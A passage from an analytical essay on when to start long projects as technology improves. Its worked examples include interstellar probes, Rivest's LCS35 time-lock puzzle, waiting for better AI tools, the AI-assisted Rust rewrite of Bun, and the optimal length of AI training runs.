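| Heller | Top speed of vehicles | 4.72% | 15 | 22 |

On Millis's figures, the ten-tonne probe should leave in about 2420, when it could make the crossing in 107 years. It would arrive around 2526, eight years before the faster probe that leaves in 2463. Millis ruled out such a slow crossing because he doubted that mission planners would tolerate more than 75 years, but keeping to that limit would delay the arrival.

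Forecasts based on energy suit large ships better than Heller's forecast does. His rate implies that the energy used per kilogram of ship grows by almost 10 per cent a year, about five times as fast as the world's energy production. Builders of very light probes could sustain that growth for a long time, because the probes need so little energy in total. But bringing Millis's colony ship to 20 per cent of light speed would take more than 90 years of the world's entire energy output at the 2007 level, before any losses. For a crewed ship, a threshold of a century or more is therefore easier to defend than one of 22 years.

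### The race to settle

In his 2013 paper, Kennedy argued that only the first arrivals can count on a return from their investment, so a best launch date will push societies into competing groups. He thought that because interstellar space has no international law, settlers could escape attack on the way or at their destination only by calculating their departure precisely.

The calculation does not support so strong a conclusion. If power grows by 2 per cent a year, a crew that planned for 1.4 per cent will still have about 250 years to wait when its better-informed rivals leave. If both crews use the correct forecast, they will have the same best departure date and arrive together.

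Kennedy advised Project Icarus, a design study for an interstellar probe, to drop the robotic mission and start developing a crewed, colonising one "from now". By his own figures, that mission should wait another 967 years before leaving for Barnard's Star. Millis also expected a long wait, but he thought it was too early to choose a propulsion system. He preferred short, affordable studies of many systems, from solar sails to faster-than-light travel.

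## Projects that can be upgraded after they start

An upgradeable project can adopt better technology after it starts. The best waits for Kennedy's settlers and for the owner of the 120-month calculation both assume a locked-in project, which can't. Settlers can't change engines halfway to Barnard's Star, but the owner of a calculation can usually save the results so far, copy them to a faster computer and carry on. An AI developer does the same by moving a training run to newer chips. If the upgrades are free and lose no work, waiting never helps.

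### Free upgrades

An owner who always has the newest technology works exp(g·t) times as fast at time t as today. The work done between the start and the finishing time T then adds up to (exp(g·T) − 1)/g. The job is complete when this equals N, so

T = ln(1 + gN)/g

If speed doubles every 18 months, the 120-month job takes about 45 months when the owner starts now and upgrades continuously. If the owner waits s months before starting, the job finishes at T = ln(exp(g·s) + gN)/g, where g is the monthly growth rate of speed and N is the job's length in months at today's speed. T increases with s for every N, so waiting always delays the finish, even for jobs longer than the 26-month threshold.

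A late start delays the finish only slightly, however. Starting the 120-month job a day later delays its finish by about four hours, and starting a year later delays it by less than three months. The early machines contribute little, completing about 13 per cent of the work in the first year. The second half of the work takes only the last 14 months.

Upgrades don't have to be continuous to beat waiting.

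| Plan for the 120-month job | Finish (month) |
|---|---|
| Start now, never upgrade | 120 |
| Wait 40 months, never upgrade | 66 |
| Start now, upgrade once in month 37 | 57 |
| Start now, upgrade every year | 50 |
| Start now, upgrade continuously | 45 |

### What brings waiting back

The yearly plan needs five computers, and the fifth, bought in month 48, brings the finish forward by only a month. If the calculation can be split, someone who can afford four computers at the outset should buy them all on the same day. Splitting the work among four computers makes it a 30-month job, for which the best wait is about four months. The job then finishes in month 30. Yearly upgrading makes more sense for people whose money arrives yearly, or for calculations that only one machine can work on at a time.

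If the owner can spend the budget only once, waiting the full time is best again. By month 66, a computer bought today will have done 66 months of work. The same money spent in month 40 buys a computer 4.6 times as fast, which can do all 120 months of work in the remaining 26 months. No other purchase date gets as much done by month 66, so splitting the money between two dates doesn't help. An owner who spends half now and half in month 40 finishes in month 75. Renting computers on a fixed monthly budget is much closer to the upgradeable case if the contracts are short.

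Switching can also take time. If moving to a machine k times as fast holds up the work for a period d, the move saves time only when the remaining work would take longer than d/(1 − 1/k) on the old machine. For example, spending a month rewriting a program for a computer twice as fast is worthwhile only if the remaining work would take more than two months on the old computer.

If none of the finished work carries over, upgrading means starting again, and the owner finishes on the same day as someone who did nothing until the upgrade arrived. The early start doesn't delay the result, but the work done before the upgrade is wasted, and avoiding that waste is the only reason to wait. If half the finished work carries over in a single well-timed upgrade, the 120-month job ends in month 61.

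### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th birthday with a time capsule to be opened about 35 years later. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, set a puzzle called LCS35, and the lab would open the capsule early if anyone solved it. He wanted the calculation to take 35 years, however many computers the solver used.

The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a published number n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to each new remainder for about 80 trillion steps in all. With n = 253, the sequence starts 2, 4, 16, 3, because 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a second computer would not speed up the work. To illustrate this, Rivest (2019) asked in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.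 He could work out the answer to the puzzle quickly because he knew the two prime numbers whose product is n, which provide a shortcut.

Rivest treated the puzzle as an upgradeable project. According to The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum* (2019), he expected the solver to run one computer continuously and replace its hardware every year with the fastest chip available. In the program that generated the puzzle, Rivest (1999) assumed an initial speed of 3,000 squarings a second, growing by 22 per cent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 per cent a year after that. The whole job would take 842 years at the 1999 speed, but yearly upgrades would cut this to 35 years.

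Under his forecast, a solver who could afford only one computer should have waited about 32 years, until 2031, and would have finished in 2045.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer in Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. He had come across it in 2015 and worked on it using one core of the ordinary Intel processor in his home computer, which ran day and night except during holidays and power cuts. The job took three and a half years, of which about three years and three months were spent computing.

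Fabrot saved his result every billion squarings, or about every 22 minutes, according to ScienceAlert. His computer was therefore doing roughly 760,000 squarings a second, about 13 times the speed Rivest had forecast for 2015 and more than three times his forecast for 2033. Rivest had allowed for six doublings in speed by 2034, but Fabrot's computer was already eight doublings above the starting speed.

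Rivest's forecast relied on an industry plan for chips to run at 10 gigahertz by 2012. They never did, mainly because of heat, according to the trading firm Jane Street, but processors came to do far more in each clock cycle. Rivest had also based his starting speed on a program written in Java, while Fabrot used a free C library that did the same arithmetic faster. Some of the eight doublings therefore reflect a misjudgment of how fast the computation could already run, rather than of future progress.

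In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest judged that he had come "within a factor of two", comparing his forecast of 35 years with the 20 that passed before someone solved the puzzle. Jane Street puts the error at a factor of ten, comparing 35 years of computing with Fabrot's three and a half. The second comparison matters more for choosing a start date. A solver with one computer who trusted the forecast would still be waiting today, more than seven years after the capsule was opened.

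### Fabrot and his rivals

Fabrot started 16 years late, but starting in 1999 and upgrading throughout would have produced the answer only about three years sooner. This estimate assumes that squaring speed rose steadily from Rivest's 3,000 a second in April 1999 to Fabrot's rate in late 2015, doubling about every two years. The 1999 starter would have finished in early 2016 after nearly 17 years of work, about 13 more than Fabrot spent. Someone who could buy only one computer should have started in early 2016 and would have finished in early 2019. Fabrot started a few months before that ideal starting date, apparently by luck. Real progress was less steady, so the dates are rough, but they show why almost nobody would choose to start in 1999 and keep upgrading.

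The last solver to start was also the fastest, a collaboration called Cryptophage led by Simon Peffers, a former Intel engineer. In mid-March 2019 it began running the same puzzle on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can rearrange for a single operation. Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University had designed a squaring method for the chip that avoids passing carried digits along the whole length of a number. The chip worked about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's computer and finished on 10 May. It would have finished before him if it had started by mid-February.

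Fabrot had worried about this and told only close friends about his project, because anyone else who knew "could have used a more powerful CPU to overtake me", he said in Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. Secrecy did not protect him from Cryptophage, whose members found the puzzle on their own. They were studying calculations with a guaranteed minimum running time, which they hoped to use to secure blockchains. Rivest had not foreseen the interest in such calculations, or how good and widely available FPGAs would become.

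Fabrot could in principle have switched to the faster method, because his saved results were ordinary numbers that any machine could continue from. When Cryptophage started its chip, he had about a month of computing left, which the same chip could have done in under two days. Jane Street later noted that people could rent a suitable $5,000 card for less than $3 an hour, so running one for two months would cost less than $4,400. The hard part was designing the circuit, so an owner whose saved work can move to any future machine may still miss an upgrade for lack of the knowledge to use it.

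Abadi, Ristea and colleagues (2023), who design puzzles of this kind, use LCS35 as their example of how hard it is to predict improvements in solving speed. Rivest has nevertheless set another puzzle. ScienceBlogs (2019) gives its size as 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as before, with a longer n. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives it an expected life of at least 15 years. Even at Cryptophage's speed, it would take about 150 years. For a solver who upgrades continuously to finish in 15 years, speed would have to double about every three years, and more often than that if we count the extra work of squaring longer numbers.

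### Waiting for AI to do the job

People now face the same choice between starting and waiting with work that AI may soon do better. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, discussed it in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in One Useful Thing in early 2024. GPT-4 was then the best model available, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly told founders not to build around its weaknesses because GPT-5 would fix most of them.

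Mollick thought he should have delayed two of his own projects. He and a game designer had made a board game that led teams through inventing new products. They were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 turned out to be better at the task than most people. Mollick then wrote instructions that had the model produce a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes, with no players. He had also spent nearly a decade helping to build teaching games and the software for making them. A written prompt could now replace much of that work.

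He suggested that anyone planning a long project ask how long it will really take, how much AI could improve by then, and whether the time saved would exceed the time spent waiting. He also asked whether AI might make the project pointless or change its purpose. Comparing the time saved with the time spent waiting gives the break-even wait rather than the best one, and it assumes the project can't adopt better technology after it starts.

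Suppose a project would take 18 months, and a model that doubles the speed of the work will appear in six. Someone who waits for the model will finish in month 15, so the project passes Mollick's test. But someone who starts now and adopts the model when it appears will have done a third of the work by then and will finish in month 12. Starting early saves time as long as the new model can use some of the first six months' work.

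One of Mollick's readers objected that a team already at work, unlike a starship crew, can adopt each new model and keep its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem. The reader advised being ready for progress as it arrives.

Mollick's board game is a harder case than the reader acknowledged, because the new technology replaced the product. His knowledge of how to lead people towards ideas was still useful, and he said he could never have got an AI to help build a game without his years of making them. He called the danger of losing such knowledge a learning trap. He also warned of an incentive trap much like Kennedy's, in which people put off everything in the hope that AI will do it someday. He advised against taking these calculations too seriously.

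Someone who expects AI to take over most of a project can still do the first few weeks of it now, because those weeks are largely for finding things out. They may show that nobody wants the result, in which case it is better to stop, no matter who would have done the rest. They also give a much better estimate of how long the project will take, which is needed to calculate the wait. This applies even to projects longer than two or three months, which Mollick's test might make a person who expects rapid progress hesitate to start.

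### Eleven days instead of a year

A software project from 2026 shows how large the savings can be. In 2021, Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Zig. By 2026 it had over 22 million downloads a month and persistent crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many such errors automatically, but switching meant translating more than half a million lines of code.

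Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI translated Bun into Rust in 11 days in May. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed other bugs or added features.

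On those figures, the break-even wait was 354 days. A team that began translating by hand in June 2025 would have finished after the AI did. But Sumner never planned to translate by hand, and without the AI he would have kept fixing bugs one at a time.

He was right not to wait until 2026 to write Bun, because five years of earlier work served as the specification for the Rust version. The AI had a complete working program to copy, and it could check its work against Bun's own tests, which contained more than a million individual checks. Those tests were written in a different language from the original program, so they worked just as well on the Rust version. People had also been using Bun throughout those five years.

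Sumner writes that the choice of programming language was, until very recently, "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. AI made it possible to change the language after the project had started. If this becomes common, people will have less reason to delay a project for fear of choosing the wrong tools, since they can have the work translated later.

Some caution is needed about the 11 days. Sumner was testing a model made by his own employer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the year of human work is his own estimate. The 11 days end when the team accepted the new code. More than a month passed before a released product used it, and the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. But the new code did reach users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming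 tool, and took this as evidence that the new version was running on millions of devices.

### Why AI trends don't give a growth rate

To calculate how long to wait for better AI, you need to know how quickly its speed at a given task is improving. The best-known measure of AI progress, the 50 per cent time horizon published by the research organisation METR, instead measures the length of task, in the time it takes people, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) stresses that this shows how much human work the AI can replace, and that when AIs do solve a task they are usually much faster than people.

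When the horizon doubles, the model can therefore manage tasks twice as long at the same success rate, but this doesn't mean that it finishes the tasks it could already do in half the time. Someone who confused the two after seeing the horizon double every four months would calculate a threshold of less than six months and postpone almost every substantial project.

The horizon can still help to estimate when an AI will be able to do a task. Until then the AI cannot do the job at all, and afterwards it may do it very quickly, so the comparison for a sudden jump applies. Waiting finishes the job sooner if the delay before a capable model arrives, plus the model's working time, is less than the time the job would take now. The delay is hard to estimate. METR put the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes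 to over 20 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that range are 14 months apart. A model that succeeds half the time is much more useful if its user can tell which attempts succeeded, as Sumner could with his tests.

Prices are no better as a substitute. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 for models of equal ability and found that the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year. Prices fell in steps as new models appeared, and did not fall from January to July 2026. For a buyer limited only by money, the average rate would give a threshold of about two years, but Zhu's margin of error allows anything from 13 months to nine years.

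Even that assumes that a task always uses the same number of tokens. Zhu's data on the price of a completed task neither establish nor rule out a fall at constant quality, because they cover few of the cheapest models and all the token counts come from the summer of 2026. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, which would cut the buyer's threshold to less than five months.

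A lower price also makes a project finish sooner only if the buyer can use the savings to run more of the work at once. If Sumner had waited another year and paid 40 per cent less per token for the same number of tokens, he would have saved about $66,000. But even an infinitely fast model could have saved him only 11 days of computing, and waiting would have meant another year of crashes and memory leaks.

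## How long to spend training an AI model

Developers make a large language model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of text for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers. Unlike the 120-month calculation, a training run has no natural length, because a developer can always train a larger model or use more text. More computing usually makes a better model, so a developer with a planned release date wants to do as much as possible before then.

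### Working to a deadline

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the model ready by date D. If it buys the chips on date S and runs them until D, the amount of computing it gets is proportional to

exp(g·S) × (D − S)

The computation a dollar buys is the performance it buys on the start date multiplied by the time left before the deadline. If R days remain, waiting another day improves performance by a fraction g, the daily growth rate, but gives up a fraction 1/R of the running time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as R is greater than 1/g. The best run therefore lasts 1/g days, which is one e-folding time (the time performance per dollar takes to grow about 2.7-fold), however distant the deadline. If the deadline is closer than that, the developer should start at once.

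This matches the rule for a job of fixed size, which also takes one e-folding time if it starts on its best date. The plan that finishes such a job earliest also does the most work by its finishing date, because a plan that did more by then would have finished sooner.

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the fixed-deadline version to AI. They assumed that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, an e-folding time of about 3.6 years. A developer with a 2030 deadline who bought chips at the start of 2022 would get eight years of work from them. The same money spent in mid-2026 would buy the equivalent of 12.4 years of work on the 2022 chips by the deadline. Spent at the start of 2029, it would buy only about seven.

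A training run can be half or twice the best length and still get most of the greatest possible amount of computing by the deadline. The shorter run gets 82 per cent of it, and the longer run gets 74 per cent.

### Chips, software and budgets

While a developer waits, methods and data also improve, so it can train an equally capable model with less computation. Its budget may grow too. If chip performance, software efficiency and budgets all grow exponentially, their effects multiply, so the combined growth rate is the sum of their continuous growth rates.

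The rate for chips was 0.28 a year. Sevilla and colleagues took the rate for software, 0.54, from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years. They got the rate for budgets by taking the growth rate of the total computing used in large training runs, 1.31 a year, and subtracting the 0.28 for better chips, which left 1.03. The three rates add up to 1.85, and one divided by that is 0.54 years, or about six and a half months.

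| What grows during the wait | Best run if the developer buys all its chips at the start | Best run if it adds chips as money arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | 3.6 years | No new money to spend |
| Chip performance and software | 1.2 years | No new money to spend |
| Chip performance and budgets | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Chip performance, software and budgets | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

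The 6.5-month figure was originally 2.5 months, because the researchers had used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for budget growth. They corrected the calculation in 2023, but the article's summary still gives a limit of under three months for developers who can't upgrade their chips.

Counting a growing budget as a reason to wait also assumes that the budget will grow even if the company waits. Investors might give less money to a company that released nothing in the meantime.

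Sevilla and colleagues expected real runs to be shorter than these limits, partly because chips break and bugs force developers to throw work away. When Meta's engineers trained a language model called OPT on 128 linked machines, they could not go more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to fix by hand. But breakdowns that waste the same share of every run don't change the best length. They shorten it only if longer runs lose a larger share, for example because an error discovered late ruins everything since the start.

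### Adding chips during a run

The last column of the table is for a developer that buys more chips as new money arrives and adds them to a training run already under way. The researchers call this hardware swapping, although the old chips keep working in their equations.

Suppose the developer is choosing between starting in September and starting in October, and expects another $10 million in October. It will spend that $10 million on October's chips either way, so the choice affects only the money it already has. In October that money would buy slightly better chips, but they would run for a month less. A growing budget therefore gives no reason to wait, and the best run length is still 3.6 years, as with chip progress alone.

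Software brings back a reason to wait if the developer has to settle its training method at the start. In May 2026 the researchers added an analysis of this case, which they credit to Sebastian DeLorenzo. Their equation for the best length, L, can be rearranged as

g(chips) × L + g(software) × W = 1

Here W is the time that the chips bought at the start would need to do the whole run alone. With a fixed budget, W equals L, and the equation gives 1.2 years. With a growing budget, the chips added later do so much of the work that W is about 17 months for a run of 10.2 months. Cutting a month from the start then loses little computing, while a better method improves all the later work. Growing budgets still shorten the best run, but by less than when the developer must buy every chip at the start.

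*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining, the main stage of training, began on 512 chips. After about nine and a half days, it moved to 1,024 chips and continued for another 35 days. If the extra chips were unavailable at first, and doubling the chips doubled the speed, starting on half the cluster finished the run just under five days sooner than waiting for the full cluster would have.

Changing the method during a run is harder. One reader of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save their progress and can resume with improved methods. Another replied that new chips often have more memory, faster connections or different number formats, which change the best design for a model. An old model may therefore run inefficiently on new chips, and changing the method halfway through can do lasting damage that nobody notices.

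OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 while its developers repeatedly changed its design. When they trained it again from scratch using the final design, the new version needed only 20 per cent as much training to beat the original 98 per cent of the time. But the developers could not have waited for that design, because they arrived at it through the first run.

### Why rented chips are different

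A buyer pays the same for a chip however long it runs, which is a reason to run it for a long time, but a renter pays by the hour. Training and evaluating Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Renting ten times as many chips for about five and a half days would cost the same and do the same work, if the training could be spread across that many chips.

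For a renter, the factor (D − S) disappears from the formula, because the amount of computing that a fixed budget buys depends only on prices at the time. If the cost of computing is falling, the renter should wait until just before the deadline and then use as many chips as possible at once. If rents are rising, as they were for H100 chips in the winter of 2025–26, the renter should start immediately.

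Sevilla and colleagues therefore did not expect their limits to apply to a developer that rents a small share of the available chips. Developers of the largest models can't follow the renter's rule very far, because cloud companies have a limited number of chips and training becomes less efficient when it is spread over too many of them.

Owners are partly in the renter's position, because after a run they can use the chips to train another model or serve customers, or rent them out. The run then uses only part of the chips' working lives, so its cost is only part of their price, and buying them shortly before the deadline wastes much less money than the formula implies. This favours shorter runs than those in the table.

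### The limit at newer growth rates

In 2025 Epoch AI updated the limit for chips and software. It estimated that software progress made training three times as efficient each year and that chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.35. Together these gains multiply what a dollar of training achieves by 4.05 a year. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40, of which software contributes 1.10 and chips 0.30. Dividing 12 months by 1.40 gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

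Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the update because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. The analysis of May 2026 shows that budget growth still matters if the training method is fixed at the start. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. Adding this growth to the equation with the 2025 rates shortens the limit from 8.6 months to between six and seven, even if part of it comes from longer runs.

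Actual training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out, and found that run length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that pace it would reach 8.6 months in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend puts a typical run for one of the largest models at a little over three months in mid-2024 and about seven months in late 2026. The mid-2024 estimate fits Meta's Llama 3, released that year, which took up to 90 days to train.

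If training runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips to sustain the same growth in computing. The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Without the contribution from longer runs, that growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year.

Newer estimates of the growth rates change the limit considerably, mostly because of software. Raising the rate for chips from 35 per cent a year to Epoch AI's later estimate of 49 per cent shortens the best run only from 8.6 months to 8.0. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the researchers behind the 2022 calculation, gives a best guess of tenfold software progress a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only about 1.6-fold when model size and the amount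 of data stay the same.

| Software progress per year | Best run, with chips improving by 49% a year |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 13.8 months |
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's interval) | 11.0 months |
| 3-fold (the 2025 update) | 8.0 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 4.4 months |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's interval) | 2.8 months |

Ho's best guess implies that training runs that followed the trend would have been too long since about May 2025. That conclusion is probably too strong, because his figure includes several kinds of progress that a developer doesn't have to wait for.

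Ho's estimate includes post-training, which refines a model after the main training run. A developer can start pretraining now and use next year's post-training methods when it reaches that stage. Similarly, Olmo 3's developers released the model, then continued its last stage of training for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced an improved version.

Some of the progress also comes from making runs larger. Ho cites an experiment comparing an older type of language model with the transformer, the design most current models use. The transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 6.3 in a small run and 26 in a run 30 times as large. A developer that waits a year without increasing its computing wouldn't get this extra gain. A software rate well below tenfold seems more appropriate for deciding when to start pretraining, although nobody has measured the right one.

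### Do developers plan this way?

In spring 2023 a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers tested the original calculation against records of past training runs. Only 95 of the 746 runs were usable, mainly because most of the other records didn't give the run's length. The longest usable run, in 2019, lasted six months. It exceeded only the strictest limit proposed at the time, 5.4 months, which allowed for combined progress in chips, software and budgets.

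The records contain little evidence that developers chose run lengths the way the formula describes. On average, their chips had been on the market for two and a half years, and the best available chips would have given them about twice as much computing per dollar. If developers had been choosing between more training time and better chips, the longer runs in any year should have used worse chips. This pattern appeared only in 2016, when the records include four runs. The results were no different when only the longest or largest runs were considered.

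The age of the chips is weaker evidence than it first seems, because a developer may sensibly reuse chips it already owns. Such a developer would be waiting only for better software, and if software improves threefold a year, its best training run would last about 11 months.

The missing trade-off is harder to dismiss. New chip generations arrive every one or two years, and most training runs are much shorter, so a short delay usually brings no better chips. People connected with EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available models, told the student they didn't plan around future chips or methods because big improvements were too hard to predict.

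The student was more than 95 per cent confident that the calculation did not describe how developers had chosen their run lengths, but still found most of its limits plausible. Sevilla largely agrees. He has since said that, as he understands it, developers mainly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later. He still expects a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and software keep improving at recent rates.

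An upper limit on training time can be correct even if no developer uses it to plan. A developer that cares about both early release and computing per dollar will choose a shorter run than one that cares only about computing per dollar. Past runs fell below the limit, but that is weak evidence for it, since developers who had never considered waiting for better technology might also have kept their runs under a year.

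Sevilla and colleagues gave another reason to expect the limit to hold. Many companies start training at different times, they argued, so in any quarter the model trained with the most computing will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. This follows only if the companies have similar budgets. If the best run lasts 8.6 months, a three-month run with the same budget and deadline gets about two-thirds as much effective computing. A 50% larger budget would make up the difference, and training costs have recently grown by that much about every four months. Competition between companies with very different budgets is therefore unlikely to push them all towards one length.

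Two recent projects reported training runs much shorter than any limit in the tables. Olmo 3 took about 56 days, including evaluation. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining the model took about 23 days on up to 512 chips, followed by a week on 64. The whole project cost an estimated €500,000. Both models were far smaller than the largest of their time, so they don't show whether the trend towards longer runs has continued among the biggest developers.

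Those developers do have a reason to delay a large run, though it is somewhat different from the one in the formula. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that a company needs to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a long and expensive run. It uses computing power for smaller experiments to check them, so it makes much of the progress it is waiting for. xAI's Grok 4 may be an example of what happens when a company's methods fall behind. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better in evaluations than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers suspect that it lacked improvements its competitors had found.

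## Danger, rivals, discounting and endless delay

The best wait for the 120-month job is about 40 months if computers double in speed every 18 months, as forecast. This also assumes that nothing ends the project early, the result is worth the same whenever the work starts, and nobody else can take the reward. Below, the owner again buys one computer and keeps it to the end.

### When the forecast is wrong

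Suppose the owner waits 40 months without checking on progress, then buys whatever is on sale. The table compares the result with that of the best plan for someone who knew the true rate from the start.

| Speed doubles every | Finish after a 40-month wait (month) | Finish on the best plan (month) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| 18 months (the forecast) | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| 36 months | 95.6 | 95.4 |
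| 72 months | 121.6 | 118.9 |
| Never | 160 | 120 |

If growth is half as fast as forecast, an owner who waits 40 months finishes the job 30 months later than expected, but almost none of that delay comes from choosing the wrong wait. The best wait at the slower rate is about 44 months, which would have finished the job less than a week earlier. Waiting 40 months still beats starting at once as long as speed doubles at least every 68 months or so, which is little more than a quarter of the forecast growth rate.

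The serious mistake is to wait for growth that never comes, because the owner then finishes in month 160 instead of month 120 and gains nothing from the delay.

Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that growth will match the forecast and that there will be none at all. If the owner must fix the start date today, waiting about 22 months, one doubling time less than originally planned, gives the earliest finish on average, in month 108. The owner does better by checking the market after six months, when the same money should buy 26 per cent more speed if the forecast is right. If there has been no growth, the owner can start at once and finish in month 126. If growth has matched the forecast, the owner can wait until month 40 as planned and finish in month 66. The average finish is then month 96, a year earlier than with the fixed date.

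### When waiting or working is dangerous

A project can also fail altogether. A funder may cancel it before it starts, or an accident may destroy the work halfway through. Let a be the risk of failure per month while the owner waits, and b the risk per month while the work is going on. If both are constant, the chance of reaching the end is

exp(−a·s − b·N·exp(−g·s))

An owner who cares only about this chance should compare the danger of one more day of waiting with the danger it removes. The extra day adds a day's risk at rate a. If the work would take L days, the wait also shortens it by g·L days, each of which carries risk b. The two balance when

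length of the work = a/(b·g)

If waiting and working are equally dangerous, this equals 1/g, and the safest plan is also the one that finishes first. Otherwise the two plans differ.

| Danger of waiting compared with working | Best wait (months) | Length of the work (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as great | 58 | 13 |
| Equal | 40 | 26 |
| Twice as great | 22 | 52 |
| Four times as great | 4 | 104 |

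Once waiting is more than about 4.6 times as dangerous as working, the owner should start immediately.

The two risks affect the best start date only through their ratio. If both become ten times as large, the project is much more likely to fail, but the best start date stays the same. A modest error in the date also does little harm. With a risk of 1 per cent a month while waiting and 0.5 per cent a month while working, the project succeeds 62 per cent of the time if it starts in month 22, 59 per cent if it starts in month 40 and 55 per cent if it starts now.

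A starship's crossing may well be more dangerous than the years of preparation at home. If it is twice as dangerous, Kennedy's crew should leave a century later than he calculated, in a ship that makes the trip in 72 years instead of 144. But a project that depends on support from successive governments may be in most danger before launch, in which case the formula gives an earlier departure in a slower ship.

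### Preferring rewards sooner

Most people would rather have a reward now than later. Economists describe the strength of this preference with a discount rate. Someone with a discount rate of 4 per cent a year values a dollar due in a year at about 96 cents today.

If the only reward for the 120-month job is a fixed sum on completion, patient and impatient owners should start on the same date. Starting at once brings the reward in month 120, and waiting 40 months brings it in month 66. Anyone who prefers sooner to later, however strongly, should choose month 66. A discount rate can still affect the start date through costs, because an owner who pays for the computer on the day the work starts has a small reason to put off the payment.

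Discounting has a larger effect when waiting makes the reward itself grow. In general, the time to stop waiting is when the reward's growth rate has fallen to the discount rate. A bottle of wine that is worth $100 today and gains $10 a year grows by 10 per cent in the first year, but after 15 years it is worth $250 and grows by only 4 per cent a year. A merchant with a discount rate of 4 per cent should sell it then. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the merchant should wait 40 years, until the bottle is worth $500.

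The same thing can happen with the 120-month job. Suppose an astronomer can feed newer observations into the calculation by starting later, so that each year of waiting makes the result 2 per cent more valuable. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, the best run lasts 13 months instead of 26 and starts in month 58. If r is the growth rate of the reward and d the discount rate,

length of the work = (1 − r/d)/g

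As r approaches d, the best wait grows without limit. If r equals or exceeds d, every start date is worse than some later one.

A donor who invests money to give away later may face this problem. *The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on when to give to charity, points out that if the money grows at one constant rate and the donor discounts the future at another, the choice depends only on which rate is higher. A donor who discounts at 4 per cent should give today if the money earns 3 per cent, but if it earns 5 per cent, waiting is always better than giving.

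### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories with equal budgets want to do the astronomer's calculation, and the first to finish takes the whole reward. Working alone, either would start in month 58 and finish in month 71. But if one plans to do that, the other can win by starting a month earlier and finishing two weeks sooner. The first then has a reason to start earlier still, and neither has a safe plan until both start in month 40 and finish in month 66.

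The undercutting stops at month 40, because a laboratory that starts earlier finishes later and loses. A race to finish first can therefore remove the part of the wait that improves the result, but not the part that saves time. In this example, allowing for the earlier finish, a reward won in month 66 is worth only about 1 per cent less than one won in month 71.

Two people who both have a key to the wine merchant's cellar are worse off. If whoever takes the bottle first can keep it, each wants to take it just before the other, so the date moves earlier until it reaches today. One of them then takes a bottle worth $100 that would have been worth $250 in 15 years, or nearly $140 in today's terms.

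Rivalry also has less effect when one side is well ahead. If one laboratory has twice the other's budget and can split the work among twice as many machines, its job is 60 months long. Without a rival, it would start in month 40 and finish in month 53. The rival can't finish before month 66 on any plan, so the larger laboratory can ignore it.

### When there is no best date

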